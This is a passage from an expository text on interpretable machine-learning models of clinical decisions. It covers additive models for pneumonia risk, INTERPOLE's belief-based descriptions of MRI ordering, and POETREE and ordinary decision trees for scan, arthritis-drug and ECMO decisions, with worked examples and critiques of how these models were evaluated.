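The later model was a generalised additive model with pairwise terms. Like the points sum for emergency admissions, it gives each factor a contribution and adds them up. But the contribution can follow a curve, so that risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. The model also includes a few two-factor tables for cases where the effect of one factor depends on another. If p is the probability of death,

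log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one factor, and each fᵢⱼ is a table for a pair of factors. The left-hand side is the link function, which converts a probability into log odds, a scale with no upper or lower limit. Logistic regression without pair terms is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

Each curve is the sum of many small decision trees that use only one factor. A method called boosting fits the trees in sequence, so that each one corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees. Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the data and averaged the results, which also showed how uncertain each part of a curve was. They then searched for pairs of factors that explained the remaining errors, and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. With the 46 single factors, this made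 56 terms. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used program, fits models of this kind.

This example uses an invented 45-year-old patient with asthma, whose hospital sends people home if their predicted risk of death is below 1%. The baseline and the age contribution below come from the real model, and the other numbers are made up.

| Term | Patient's value | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|---|
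| Baseline | | −2.20 |
| Age | 45 | −0.27 |
| Asthma | yes | −0.35 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | not measured | −0.20 |
| Breaths per minute | 24 | −0.25 |
| Cancer | no | −0.10 |
| Age and cancer together | 45, no | −0.05 |
| The other 50 terms | | −1.20 |
| **Total** | | **−4.62** |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^4.62), or about 0.98%, so the patient goes home. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the total rises to −4.27 and the risk to 1.4%. If the doctor sets it to 0.35 instead, the risk becomes 1.9%. Either edit would lead to admission, and the doctor can see why.

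Caruana and colleagues fitted the model to the same 14,199 patients, with the same split between training and testing. It was more accurate than the alternatives they tried:

| Model | AUROC for death |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single factors only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

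The paper reports only that the 1990s network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUROC on these records, which would put it roughly level with the additive model. Much of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from the detail in its curves. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges for the regression, and when the additive model used the same ranges, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

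### What a doctor can see in the curves

The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to 50, reaches zero at about 70, and climbs to +0.35 at 86. A doctor would expect most of this, but the curve also jumps at 67 and 86, and falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the jump at 86 may arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They attribute the fall after 100 to the small number of patients that old. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) warned that jumps at round numbers almost always have social causes, and removed the fall by forcing the curve never to go down.

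Some of the curves reflect record-keeping more than disease. The heart-rate curve has a strange shape because the hospitals' database stored both normal and missing values as zero, leaving no heart rates between 40 and 120 in the records. Similarly, the model gives patients a lower risk if nobody measured their blood urea nitrogen, presumably because doctors don't order this test for people who look well. If a hospital started testing everyone, that part of the curve would stop being useful.

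Spotting these problems requires medical knowledge. The asthma term stands out because it contradicts what doctors know, but a wrong curve that looked plausible might go unnoticed. Caruana and colleagues interpreted the curves themselves and did not test whether other doctors would notice the same problems.

The same researchers also fitted a much larger additive model to hospital readmissions, with 3,956 factors and more than 4,000 terms. Nobody will check that many curves, so the researchers sorted the terms by how much each added to a given patient's risk. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning within 30 days, and the top four terms all counted earlier hospital stays. Those terms explain the prediction faithfully, but a reader can't tell from them what is wrong with the patient. The next two terms, for large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug, were more informative.

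### When an edit does not remove the pattern

Because the model is a sum, changing one term leaves the others unchanged. This makes editing easy, but it can leave part of the unwanted pattern behind, because several factors may carry the same information. For example, an asthma patient may also wheeze or have a chronic lung disease on record. Dropping asthma from the data and retraining could make the problem worse, because the curves for these related factors would change to capture its effect. It is safer to keep asthma in the data during training and edit its term afterwards.

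Even that may not be enough here. One of the 46 factors is the number of diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten diseases it counts. Suppose the asthma term contributes a, and each disease in the count adds c. Having asthma then changes the patient's score by a + c. The computer could raise c by any amount and lower the terms for all ten diseases by the same amount without changing a single prediction. So the data determine the sum but not how it divides, just as the invented hospital records could not separate confusion from arrival by ambulance. These two invented versions of the model make identical predictions until someone edits them:

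| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma term (a) | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| Added by the disease count (c) | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Total effect of asthma before editing | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Total effect after setting the asthma term to zero | +0.05 | −0.10 |

In version B, asthma still lowers the predicted risk after the repair, even though its own curve is now flat. A doctor who edits a curve should therefore also check how the full predictions change for asthma patients.

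The doctor also has to choose the new value without much help from the data. Zero means asthma makes no difference, which is probably too optimistic for a patient at home, and any positive number is a medical judgement. Test accuracy can't show which value is right, because the test patients received the same intensive care as the training patients. A correct repair would probably lower the model's test accuracy slightly. Caruana points out that the unedited model is right for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual treatment, and that it needs repair only before doctors use it to choose the treatment.

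### Whether readable models still cost accuracy

The pneumonia results are old and come from one dataset, so they can't settle Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate. More recent studies have compared methods on many tabular datasets, which have rows and columns like these hospital records. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared additive models with black boxes and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

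*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares only readable models with one another, on 216 datasets. Where the task was to predict a quantity, such as a price, explainable boosting machines ranked first and plain linear models were among the worst, so choosing the simplest form can mean worse predictions. Where the task was to predict one of two outcomes, such as death or survival, explainable boosting machines had only a slight lead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers also could not predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best on it. For a decision like admission, it therefore makes sense to try a short rule list or a small tree before settling for 56 curves, since the simpler model may do about as well.

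Black boxes have also improved. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks pretrained on many tables, so they can make predictions for a new table with little or no further training. Recent examples include *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), and *OmniTabBench* (2026) compares such models with boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. Kruschel and colleagues first released their results as a preprint in 2024, before these systems appeared, so their finding may not extend to the newest black boxes. Like Rudin, *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) limits the claim to data with meaningful factors, but it also requires that the number of factors be moderate.

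If a foundation model beat an additive model by 0.01 or 0.02 on the pneumonia records, a hospital would still need to know why, because some of the gain might come from predicting more precisely which patients intensive care had saved.

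## Ordering a brain scan: decisions described through the doctor's beliefs

The pneumonia models worked from a single record for each patient. A doctor who follows someone with memory problems for several years must base decisions on the patient's history, and the same test result can mean different things depending on what came before it. Hüyük and colleagues designed INTERPOLE, a method first presented in 2021, for decisions of this kind. They describe a doctor as holding a belief about the patient's condition, revising it at each visit, and then acting on it.

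The model was fitted to the records of 1,737 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study of healthy older people, people with mild memory loss and people with Alzheimer's disease. At each visit, the doctor decides whether to order an MRI scan of the brain. The model assumes that every patient is in one of three states (normal, mild impairment or dementia), which the doctor cannot observe directly.

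*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) describes the same prediction task, in which the doctor sees two pieces of evidence at each visit. One is a dementia rating with three levels. The other is the result of any scan at the previous visit, which shows whether the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, is smaller than average, average or larger than average. With "no scan" as a fourth result, there are twelve possible combinations.

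### How the belief changes

A belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. Let b(s) be the doctor's old probability for state s, a the last action and z the new evidence. The new probability for state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(z | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), divided by the total of this expression over all three states.

T is the probability that a patient in state s has moved to state s′ by the next visit, and O is the probability of seeing evidence z if the patient is now in state s′. The formula is Bayes' rule, adjusted for the chance that the patient gets worse between visits.

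In an invented case, a doctor believes a patient has a 75% chance of being normal and a 25% chance of having mild impairment. The doctor assumes that, before the next visit, 20% of normal patients develop mild impairment and 40% of mildly impaired patients develop dementia. Real patients decline much more slowly, but these rates keep the arithmetic short. The scan then shows a small hippocampus.

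| | Normal | Mild impairment | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the last visit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After allowing for decline | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a small hippocampus in this state | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Product of the two rows above | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| New belief | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.30, and dividing each by 0.30 gives the last row. The doctor now considers mild impairment as likely as normal ageing.

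Like a recurrent neural network, INTERPOLE summarises the patient's history as a list of numbers, but each one is a quantity that doctors have a name for.

### From a belief to a scan

Each action has a mean point, which is itself a set of three probabilities in the examples here. The closer the doctor's belief is to an action's mean point, the more likely the doctor is to choose that action:

P(a | b) = e^(−η‖b − μₐ‖²) / Σₖ e^(−η‖b − μₖ‖²).

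Here μₐ is the mean point for action a, k runs over all the actions, and ‖b − μₐ‖² is the squared distance between b and μₐ, the sum of the squared differences between their three pairs of numbers. The sharpness, η, controls how consistent the doctor is. When η is zero, every action is equally likely, and when it is very high, the doctor almost always takes the action whose mean point is nearest to b.

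Suppose η is 5 and the doctor holds the belief from the last example.

| | Normal | Mild impairment | Dementia | Squared distance from the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's belief | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Mean point for a scan | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Mean point for no scan | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.26 |

P(scan) = e^(−5 × 0.08) / (e^(−5 × 0.08) + e^(−5 × 0.26)) = 0.670 / (0.670 + 0.273) ≈ 0.71.

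With only two actions, this formula simplifies to a weighted sum. For the doctor in the example, the log odds of a scan are

−4.9 × b(normal) + 6.1 × b(mild impairment) + 2.1 × b(dementia),

which comes to 0.9 for this patient, or a probability of 0.71 again. So this is another points sum, like the one for emergency admissions, except that the factors are the doctor's beliefs. A reader can also work out what would have changed the decision. If the doctor moved about eight percentage points of belief from mild impairment to normal, a scan would be no more likely than not. But Pace and colleagues object that a description in terms of beliefs leaves it obscure which observation mattered.

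Different combinations of sharpness and mean points can give the same weighted sum. If the sharpness were 10 and the mean points were (0.35, 0.475, 0.175) for a scan and (0.65, 0.225, 0.125) for no scan, every probability would be the same. The recorded decisions can therefore determine at most the three weights, so a clinician shouldn't take the mean point for a scan to describe the typical scanned patient.

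### What the regions can and cannot express

The possible beliefs can be drawn as a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state. A patient's history is a path through the triangle, and a straight line separates the region where the doctor usually orders a scan from the region where the doctor usually does not.

This form can describe doctors who scan patients with mild impairment but stop once they have diagnosed dementia. One straight line can separate the mild-impairment corner from the other two, for example with mean points of (0, 1, 0) for a scan and (0.5, 0, 0.5) for no scan. Pace and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to argue that the no-scan region would need to be in separate pieces, which the form cannot represent.

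The line causes trouble when the doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to be normal or to have dementia, because the log odds for that belief are always the average of the log odds at the two corners. If the doctor scans neither patients who are certainly normal nor patients who certainly have dementia, the model has to predict no scan for this patient too, although this may be the patient who needs it most. INTERPOLE would therefore make a doctor who behaved sensibly in such cases look erratic.

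### Rewards as an explanation

Hüyük and colleagues also rejected reward functions, because a reward function leaves the reader to work out the reason for a particular decision. That takes some calculation even in an invented example with just two states. A doctor gains 10 for a correct diagnosis and nothing for a wrong one, and loses 1 for ordering a scan. The scan gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the patient has dementia. If the doctor thinks dementia is 60% likely, diagnosing it immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Scanning first and following the result is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, so the doctor should scan. The two options are worth the same at 70% and, by symmetry, at 30%. The doctor should therefore scan whenever the probability of dementia is between 30% and 70%.

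A reader who has only the rewards must do this calculation to predict a decision. With many visits, the doctor must also consider what each scan would make possible later, so the reader needs a computer to do the calculation. INTERPOLE would give the range directly, since mean points at 10%, 50% and 90% put its boundaries at 30% and 70%.

Rewards, however, can help predict how doctors will respond to new equipment. If the hospital bought a scanner that was right 90% of the time, scanning would be worth 8 and the range would widen to between 20% and 80%. This change can be predicted from the reward function but not from the old boundaries, so a health service that wants such predictions may prefer the rewards.

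But this advantage depends on doctors choosing the best action for their rewards, which Pace and colleagues note is an assumption of inverse reinforcement learning. If a doctor ordered too many scans out of habit, the method would tend to infer rewards that penalize scans only slightly. INTERPOLE does not need this assumption, since its boundaries can be anywhere, including where no sensible set of values would justify them.

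### Fitting beliefs that may be mistaken

The records contain neither the patients' true states nor the doctors' beliefs, so the computer has to infer both kinds of quantity from the evidence and the actions. It starts with a guess at all the unknown numbers, which are the first belief, T, O, the mean points and the sharpness. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current guess, it calculates how likely each patient was to be in each state at each visit.
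2. It adjusts the numbers to make the recorded evidence and actions more probable, while a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, discourages extreme values.

The procedure stops when further adjustments no longer improve the fit. It is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting models with hidden states. It needs only existing records, so nobody has to experiment on patients.

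The same T and O must fit both the evidence and the actions. Fitting the evidence moves them towards the true course of the disease, while fitting the actions moves them towards what the doctor seems to have believed about it. The fitted beliefs may therefore be wrong about the world, as they should be if the doctor was mistaken.

Hüyük and colleagues tested this with a simulated doctor who acted once about 90% sure but updated beliefs in a biased way. A rival method put the doctor's threshold at 70%. To see how that can happen, using invented numbers, suppose a doctor starts out 50% sure that a patient has a disease and thinks each positive test triples the odds, when it really multiplies them by only 1.5. After two positive tests, the doctor believes the odds are 9 to 1, or 90%, and acts. The correct odds are 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. An observer who assumes the doctor reads the tests correctly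 will therefore conclude that the doctor is reckless, when the doctor is actually cautious but misinformed.

This distinction matters for improving practice, since a reckless doctor needs a stricter threshold and a misinformed one needs better information about the test. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) extends the approach into a general framework for describing decision-makers that covers suboptimal actions and imperfect knowledge of the environment as well as biased beliefs.

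However, both accounts predict that the doctor will act after two positive tests. Patients who start with different risks may help tell them apart, but only if we know something about the doctor's initial beliefs. In a simulation, the researchers know the true threshold and can check the answer against it, but they had no such check for the Alzheimer's records.

The doctor in that simulation also acted on beliefs, so Pace and colleagues simulated one who did not. This doctor treated anyone who had tested positive at the current visit or either of the previous two, and ignored ten irrelevant measurements. INTERPOLE predicted the treatments fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but did not identify the rule. A recurrent network scored 0.98. A belief can rise after a positive test and then fade, but this only approximates the rule.

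### How well the model predicts the scans

*Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the original figures for INTERPOLE on the real records, an AUROC of 0.60 and a Brier score of 0.17. Pace and colleagues list a recurrent network at 0.59 and 0.18 on the same task. By these figures, INTERPOLE's readability did not make it less accurate than the recurrent network.

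INTERPOLE's AUROC of 0.60 is not much better than chance, and the recurrent network it was compared with may have been a weak baseline. Deuschel and colleagues trained their own recurrent network, which scored 0.72. Logistic regression, a weighted sum and one of the simplest readable models, scored 0.66, so it also predicted the scans better than INTERPOLE did.

Pace and colleagues also ran INTERPOLE themselves, on 1,625 patients, and obtained an AUROC of 0.44, which is worse than chance. The three groups may have prepared the data or tuned the models differently, so none of these gaps precisely measures how much accuracy INTERPOLE loses. Still, the later results make it hard to argue that describing doctors through their beliefs sacrifices little accuracy here.

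Weak prediction is a bigger problem for a description of doctors' behaviour than for a tool that only has to be useful on average. A belief path can look like a complete account of one patient's care even when the model behind it can barely predict which visits led to a scan.

### Late scans, unnecessary scans and the study's timetable

Hüyük and colleagues used the fitted model to review patients' past care. About 6.5% of patients seemed to have been scanned later than they should have been. The researchers also judged that 19% of the scans might have been unnecessary.

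A scan that leaves the doctor's belief unchanged may still have been worth ordering, even if the fitted beliefs are right. Suppose the doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to be normal or mildly impaired, and half of the patients in each group have an average hippocampus. An average result then leaves the doctor's belief unchanged, and half of all such scans will end this way. The other half will shift the belief, and nobody can know beforehand which result a patient will get. Pace and colleagues use a stricter definition of a low-value scan, which requires both that the scan barely changed the doctor's belief and that the doctor could have foreseen this.

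They also found that 6.7% of patients had late scans, which is close to the earlier figure. Although this result comes from a different kind of model, it may not confirm the earlier one, because both analyses treat a visit without a scan as a doctor's decision not to order one, and the study's own documents make that doubtful.

ADNI's *Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Protocol* (2005) sets the dates of the scans in advance. Everyone has one at screening, and the later ones depend on the group:

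| Group at enrolment | Months of the main follow-up scans |
|---|---|
| Normal | 6, 12, 24, 36 |
| Mild impairment | 6, 12, 18, 24, 36 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 6, 12, 24 |

Staff were to give the dementia rating at these same visits. The first phase had an enrolment target of only 800 people, so the 1,737 patients must include many from later phases, which had their own timetables. ADNI's *3T MRI Technical Procedures Manual* (2011), for the second phase, schedules scans for new participants at screening, after three months, after six months and then every year.

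If staff followed these schedules, a missing scan would rarely mean that a doctor had considered one and decided against it. The patient may have missed the appointment, refused the scan, or had a pacemaker fitted, which rules out an MRI. The scan may have failed a quality check, or the schedule may not have included one. For example, the optional month 36 visit for people with Alzheimer's disease included the dementia rating but no scan. A model that treats every missing scan as a doctor's choice could learn from such visits that doctors stop scanning patients once they have dementia. A reader would have no reason to question that policy, because it would be medically sensible.

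The timetable may also explain part of the gap in accuracy. A recurrent network can track how many visits a patient has had and so learn something about when the next scan is due. INTERPOLE can't do this directly, because its beliefs cover only three states of health and don't include the date. If so, that part of the network's advantage comes from learning the study's schedule and isn't evidence that it models the doctors' reasoning better. A simple test would be to compare both models with one that uses only the patient's group and the month of the visit.

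Hüyük and colleagues do not claim to recover anyone's real intentions, only to describe how the doctors effectively behave. This is reasonable if doctors make the decisions without thinking in probabilities, much as a weighted sum can describe a magistrate who never adds anything up. It helps less if a research protocol made the decisions. The "late" and "unnecessary" figures then mostly reflect attendance and scheduling, and a hospital should not use them to judge its doctors.

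### What nine clinicians preferred

The researchers also surveyed nine clinicians about the form of the explanations. All nine preferred the path of beliefs to the patient's raw history, and seven preferred the decision regions to a reward function.

Nine people are enough to suggest that the first preference is real. If each had chosen by tossing a coin, all nine would have picked the beliefs in only one of every 512 surveys, on average. The second result is weaker, because seven or more out of nine would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

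The alternatives that the clinicians compared with INTERPOLE matter more than the numbers. A raw history is a list of ratings and scan results that the reader has to interpret alone, so almost any competent summary should be easier to understand. A reward function is hard to read for someone who has never used one. The clinicians did not compare INTERPOLE with a short rule or a points sum, which doctors already use. When Pace and colleagues asked five other clinicians to rate how understandable several models were, INTERPOLE received 7.3 out of 10, behind two kinds of decision tree.

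The clinicians may also have been responding to the names of the states. Before fitting the model, researchers chose "normal", "mild impairment" and "dementia", terms familiar to any doctor in the field. But swapping "normal" and "dementia" throughout the fitted numbers would leave the predicted evidence and actions exactly the same, so the names have to come from the prior or from the researchers' reading of the results. The division into three states is also an assumption. No corner of the triangle represents memory loss caused by depression, so the model would have to place a patient with that condition somewhere among the three existing states.

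Clinicians might therefore have liked a wrong belief path just as much if it were drawn in the same triangle with the same labels. A more informative survey would show clinicians some paths from the fitted model and others from a model fitted to shuffled records, then ask them to predict whether the doctor ordered a scan at the next visit.

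## Brain scans and arthritis drugs: decisions described as trees

INTERPOLE explains a doctor's decision to order a scan through the doctor's beliefs, which nobody can observe. A decision tree instead uses questions about recorded facts, such as "is the dementia rating severe?" Many clinical guidelines already take this form, so doctors need little help to read one. But an ordinary tree covers one visit at a time, whereas doctors also consider a patient's past.

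Pace and colleagues designed POETREE (Policy Extraction through Decision Trees) to add memory to a decision tree. They tested it on the same task as INTERPOLE, predicting whether doctors in the Alzheimer's study would order a brain scan.

### How the tree grows and remembers

An ordinary split sends each patient either left or right. POETREE learns with soft splits, which divide each patient between the two branches. The probability of going right is

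p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u).

The x's are the observations from this visit and a few numbers that summarise the patient's history. The probability of reaching a leaf, where a path through the tree ends, is the product of the probabilities along the path. With soft splits, a small change in a weight changes the prediction only slightly, so the computer can improve all the weights gradually. Every patient also contributes a little to every part of the tree, which helps when there are only a few thousand patients.

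Each leaf outputs a probability for each action, a forecast of what the doctor will observe next time, and a new summary of the patient's history. The tree takes this summary as input at the next visit, so Pace and colleagues call the model a recurrent decision tree.

For the Alzheimer's records, eight numbers summarize a patient's history. In this version, the tree assigns each patient to the leaf they are most likely to reach, and every patient at a given leaf gets the same eight numbers. Apart from its starting value, the summary can therefore take only as many values as there are leaves, so a reader could replace the eight numbers with "ended at leaf 3 last time" without losing information.

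The computer builds the tree in steps:

1. It fits a very small tree.
2. It replaces a leaf with a new split and two leaves, which start as near-copies of the old one, and fits only the new parts.
3. It keeps the split if this improves the AUROC on patients held back from training. Otherwise it restores the old leaf. It repeats this until no further split helps.
4. It refits the whole tree and removes branches that few patients reach.

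The resulting trees were about three questions deep.

A doctor can't easily read a split that adds up a dozen weighted numbers, so Pace and colleagues then reduce each split to one threshold. They add the history's contribution to the constant b, which gives a new constant b′. They keep only the observation x from this visit that has the largest weight, w. If w is positive, the question becomes "is x greater than −b′/w?" The threshold can change between visits because b′ depends on the history.

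### One patient at two visits

In an invented tree, r is the dementia rating (0 for normal, 1 for questionable, 2 for severe). Let v be 1 if the last scan showed a small hippocampus and 0 otherwise. The history is a single number, h, which starts at 0. The tree has two splits:

- P(dementia is already clear) = σ(4r + v − 7)
- If it is not clear, P(there is cause for concern) = σ(3v + r + 2h − 2)

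The "clear" leaf gives a 10% chance of a scan, the "concern" leaf 80%, and the "no concern" leaf 30%. The "concern" leaf also sets h to 0.9 for the next visit.

At the first visit, the patient has a questionable rating and a small hippocampus. The sums are −2 and 2, so the probabilities are 12% and 88%. The patient most likely reaches the "concern" leaf, and the tree predicts a scan.

At the second visit, the rating is still questionable but the scan shows an average hippocampus. The first sum is now −3, or 5%. The second is 0 + 1 + 1.8 − 2 = 0.8, or 69%, so the tree predicts another scan. For a new patient with the same results, only the history would differ: h would be 0 and the second sum −1, or 27%, so the tree would predict no scan. Pace and colleagues describe similar caution in their fitted tree, where a patient with early symptoms may get another scan even after an acceptable result.

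The first split reduces to r > 1.75, or "is the rating severe?" At the first visit, the second reduces to v > 0.67, or "is the hippocampus small?" A doctor could memorise this tree: no scan if the rating is severe, otherwise a scan if the hippocampus is small.

At the second visit, b′ is −0.2 and the threshold for v falls to 0.07. The patient's v is 0, so the readable tree predicts no scan, whereas the full tree predicted one. The predictions differ because the simplification dropped the rating from this split, and the rating had been decisive in the full tree.

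Pace and colleagues partly repair this by adding the forecast values of the dropped observations to b′. If the last leaf forecast a questionable rating, b′ becomes 0.8 and the threshold becomes −0.27. Every patient passes that threshold, so the question disappears and the tree predicts a scan for anyone whose rating is not severe. That prediction is right for this patient, but the reader can no longer see that the hippocampus mattered.

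### What five clinicians understood

Pace and colleagues asked five practising UK clinicians to score several models out of ten for how well they could understand the decision-making process. The clinicians did not know which method the researchers had designed.

| Model | Understanding, out of 10 | AUROC for predicting scans |
|---|---|---|
| Static tree (current visit only) | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 |
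| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent network with feature importance | 0.3 | 0.59 |

The 0.44 comes from Pace and colleagues' own run of INTERPOLE, whose designers reported 0.60. All five clinicians preferred trees to belief regions, and belief regions to the network. They said a flow chart was closest to their own approach of ruling out diagnoses and tests one at a time. They also pointed out that patients usually move in a line from normal ageing through mild impairment to dementia, which INTERPOLE's triangle does not show.

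The survey illustrated the network with a table of each visit's observations, eight unlabelled history numbers and the action, which almost anyone would find hard to follow. The network's score of 0.3 therefore probably doesn't reflect the value of feature importance, a post-hoc explanation that estimates how much each input contributed. The score of 5.0 for a hybrid, in which a neural network summarised the history and a tree made the decision, is more informative. The hybrid predicted about as well as POETREE, so its opaque memory seems to have lowered its score by more than three points, even though the decision itself was a tree.

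The scores measure how well the clinicians felt they understood each model. Nobody asked them to predict what a model would do with a new patient, so a clinician could give a tree 9 out of 10 and still misread it. The static tree also gave them much less to understand.

### Why the clearest model predicted so little

The clinicians understood the static tree best, but it predicted scans barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53. Its Brier score was 0.25, the same as predicting a 50% chance of a scan for every patient.

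The tree's form was not the main problem. Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, fitted ordinary trees to 1,605 patients from the same study and varied what the trees could use:

| Information available to the tree | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Current visit only | 0.54 |
| Current visit and previous action | 0.54 |
| The same, plus the highest past values | 0.54 |
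| The same, plus averages of past values | 0.58 |
| The same, plus totals of past values | 0.65 |

With totals, the ordinary tree did slightly better than a recurrent tree like POETREE (0.63) and nearly as well as a recurrent neural network (0.68). The ordinary tree is also easier to read, because a doctor can interpret "two earlier visits with a questionable rating" but not a list of history numbers.

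Totals may have helped for a reason unrelated to medicine. Every visit has exactly one rating, so the totals for the three ratings add up to the number of visits so far. Averages and highest values don't contain this number. A tree can use it to learn part of the study's scan timetable, but the totals also count earlier scans, so they don't prove that the timetable explains the benefit. Matsson and colleagues suggest that the remaining unpredictability comes from differences between hospitals and doctors.

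Pace and colleagues note that POETREE's tree stops ordering scans once a patient has clear dementia, as a published guideline recommends, but the timetable could produce the same branch. They flag another 8.4% of visits as anomalous because the model gave a scan a 90% probability and the doctor did not order one. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong on about one in ten such predictions, so many of these visits may be ordinary prediction errors.

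### What a readable tree hides, and what it costs

Pace and colleagues objected that belief regions hide the effect of single observations. To find out whether a scan result changed the decision, a clinician using INTERPOLE would have to substitute another result and redo the belief update. In a tree, the scan result appears in a question. POETREE has only part of this advantage, because its history numbers change the thresholds and the clinicians found those numbers hard to interpret too.

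The simplified tree is also less accurate. The full tree, with weighted splits, has an AUROC of 0.62. Reducing the splits to single thresholds lowers this to 0.59, the same as for the recurrent network in the survey. The clinicians looked at the simplified tree, so the 8.3 should be paired with 0.59.

The reduction lowered the share of scan decisions that POETREE predicted correctly from 77.6% to 74.7%, and adding the forecasts raised it to 75.4%. For antibiotic prescriptions in intensive care, the share fell from 79.9% to 75.9%, and the forecasts barely helped. Deuschel and colleagues, who propose a rival method, object that the simplification sacrifices performance, especially when there are many observations. Matsson and colleagues found that the steps "drastically reduced" performance in their own version and left them out, so their score of 0.63 comes from a tree that a doctor could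 not easily read.

Pace and colleagues also tried penalising weights increasingly heavily during training, so that each split would depend mostly on one observation. The full and simplified trees then performed equally well, but both had an AUROC of only 0.52.

An ordinary tree with totals avoids this problem because its splits have one threshold from the start. It also did better than the unsimplified recurrent tree on three other tasks that Matsson and colleagues tested:

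| Decision | Ordinary tree with totals | Recurrent tree |
|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drugs | 0.965 | 0.900 |
| Treatment for sepsis | 0.923 | 0.770 |
| Intensive care for chronic lung disease | 0.967 | 0.819 |

POETREE's learned memory worked best on simulated data, where it reached an AUROC of 0.99 for the doctor whose rule INTERPOLE had failed to identify. For this task the researchers needed more complicated leaves, in which the new summary also depended on the old one. As a result, a reader could no longer replace the summary with the number of the last leaf.

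### Two trees for one prescription

The score of 0.965 for arthritis drugs is only slightly higher than the 0.947 scored by a tree that used nothing but the patient's previous drug. That tree did well because most patients stay on the same treatment from one visit to the next. A tree that used the patient's current condition but not the previous drug scored 0.588. A model can therefore predict prescriptions very well without explaining why doctors change them.

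In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and colleagues (2025) study 1,565 patients from an American registry for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. Doctors usually start with a conventional drug. If that fails, they may add either a biologic, most often one that blocks an inflammatory protein called TNF, or a newer kind of drug called a JAK inhibitor. The researchers grouped the treatments into eight options, including combinations and no drug at all.

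When the researchers fitted an ordinary tree, one side of it first split patients mainly by the drug they were already taking, then repeated many of the same questions in each branch. So the researchers fitted one tree to predict whether a patient would switch treatment and another, using only the visits where a switch happened, to predict the new treatment.

Write s for the probability of switching and q(k) for the drug tree's probability of treatment k. If c is the current treatment, then

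P(c) = 1 − s, and for any other treatment, P(k) = s × q(k) / (1 − q(c)).

The division is necessary because the drug tree may assign some probability to the patient's current treatment. A leaf can group patients who were on different drugs, and some of them may have switched to the drug this patient already takes.

Take an invented patient on a TNF drug alone, with a 20% chance of switching:

| Treatment | Drug tree, q(k) | If the patient switches | Final probability |
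|---|---|---|---|
| TNF drug alone (current) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| TNF drug with a conventional drug | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Another biologic alone | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| JAK inhibitor alone | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

A rheumatologist can now ask separately why a patient might need a change and why one new drug is more likely than another. In the fitted switch tree, patients often changed treatment after a period with no drug or with only a conventional one, and high disease activity made a change more likely. For a large group of other patients, the chance of a change was below 7%. In the drug tree, the previous drug still strongly predicted the next one. For example, patients on a TNF drug alone were likely to move to a TNF drug combined with a conventional one.

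The researchers compared the models on 50 random splits of the data. They also tried adding a third tree for the first visit, when doctors' choices are more predictable.

| Model | AUROC, arthritis | AUROC, sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary tree | 0.920 | 0.869 |
| Switch tree and drug tree | 0.928 | 0.860 |
| The same, plus a tree for the first visit | 0.949 | 0.868 |
| Recurrent network | 0.918 | 0.881 |

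Most of the gain for arthritis came from the tree for the first visit. Separating the two questions added only 0.008, so the main argument for it is readability, which Matsson and colleagues did not test with rheumatologists. The extra trees did not help for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treating sepsis adjust fluids and blood-pressure drugs continuously, so "switch or stay" is not a natural description of their decisions.

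Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) divide decisions in a similar way in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*. They studied 78 children on ECMO, a machine that supports patients whose heart or lungs are failing. One model predicts whether clinicians will make a change in the next hour, and another predicts the direction of the change. A tabular foundation model did better overall than boosted trees or an ordinary neural network. They then fitted small trees, at most three questions deep, to find where each model disagreed with the clinicians.

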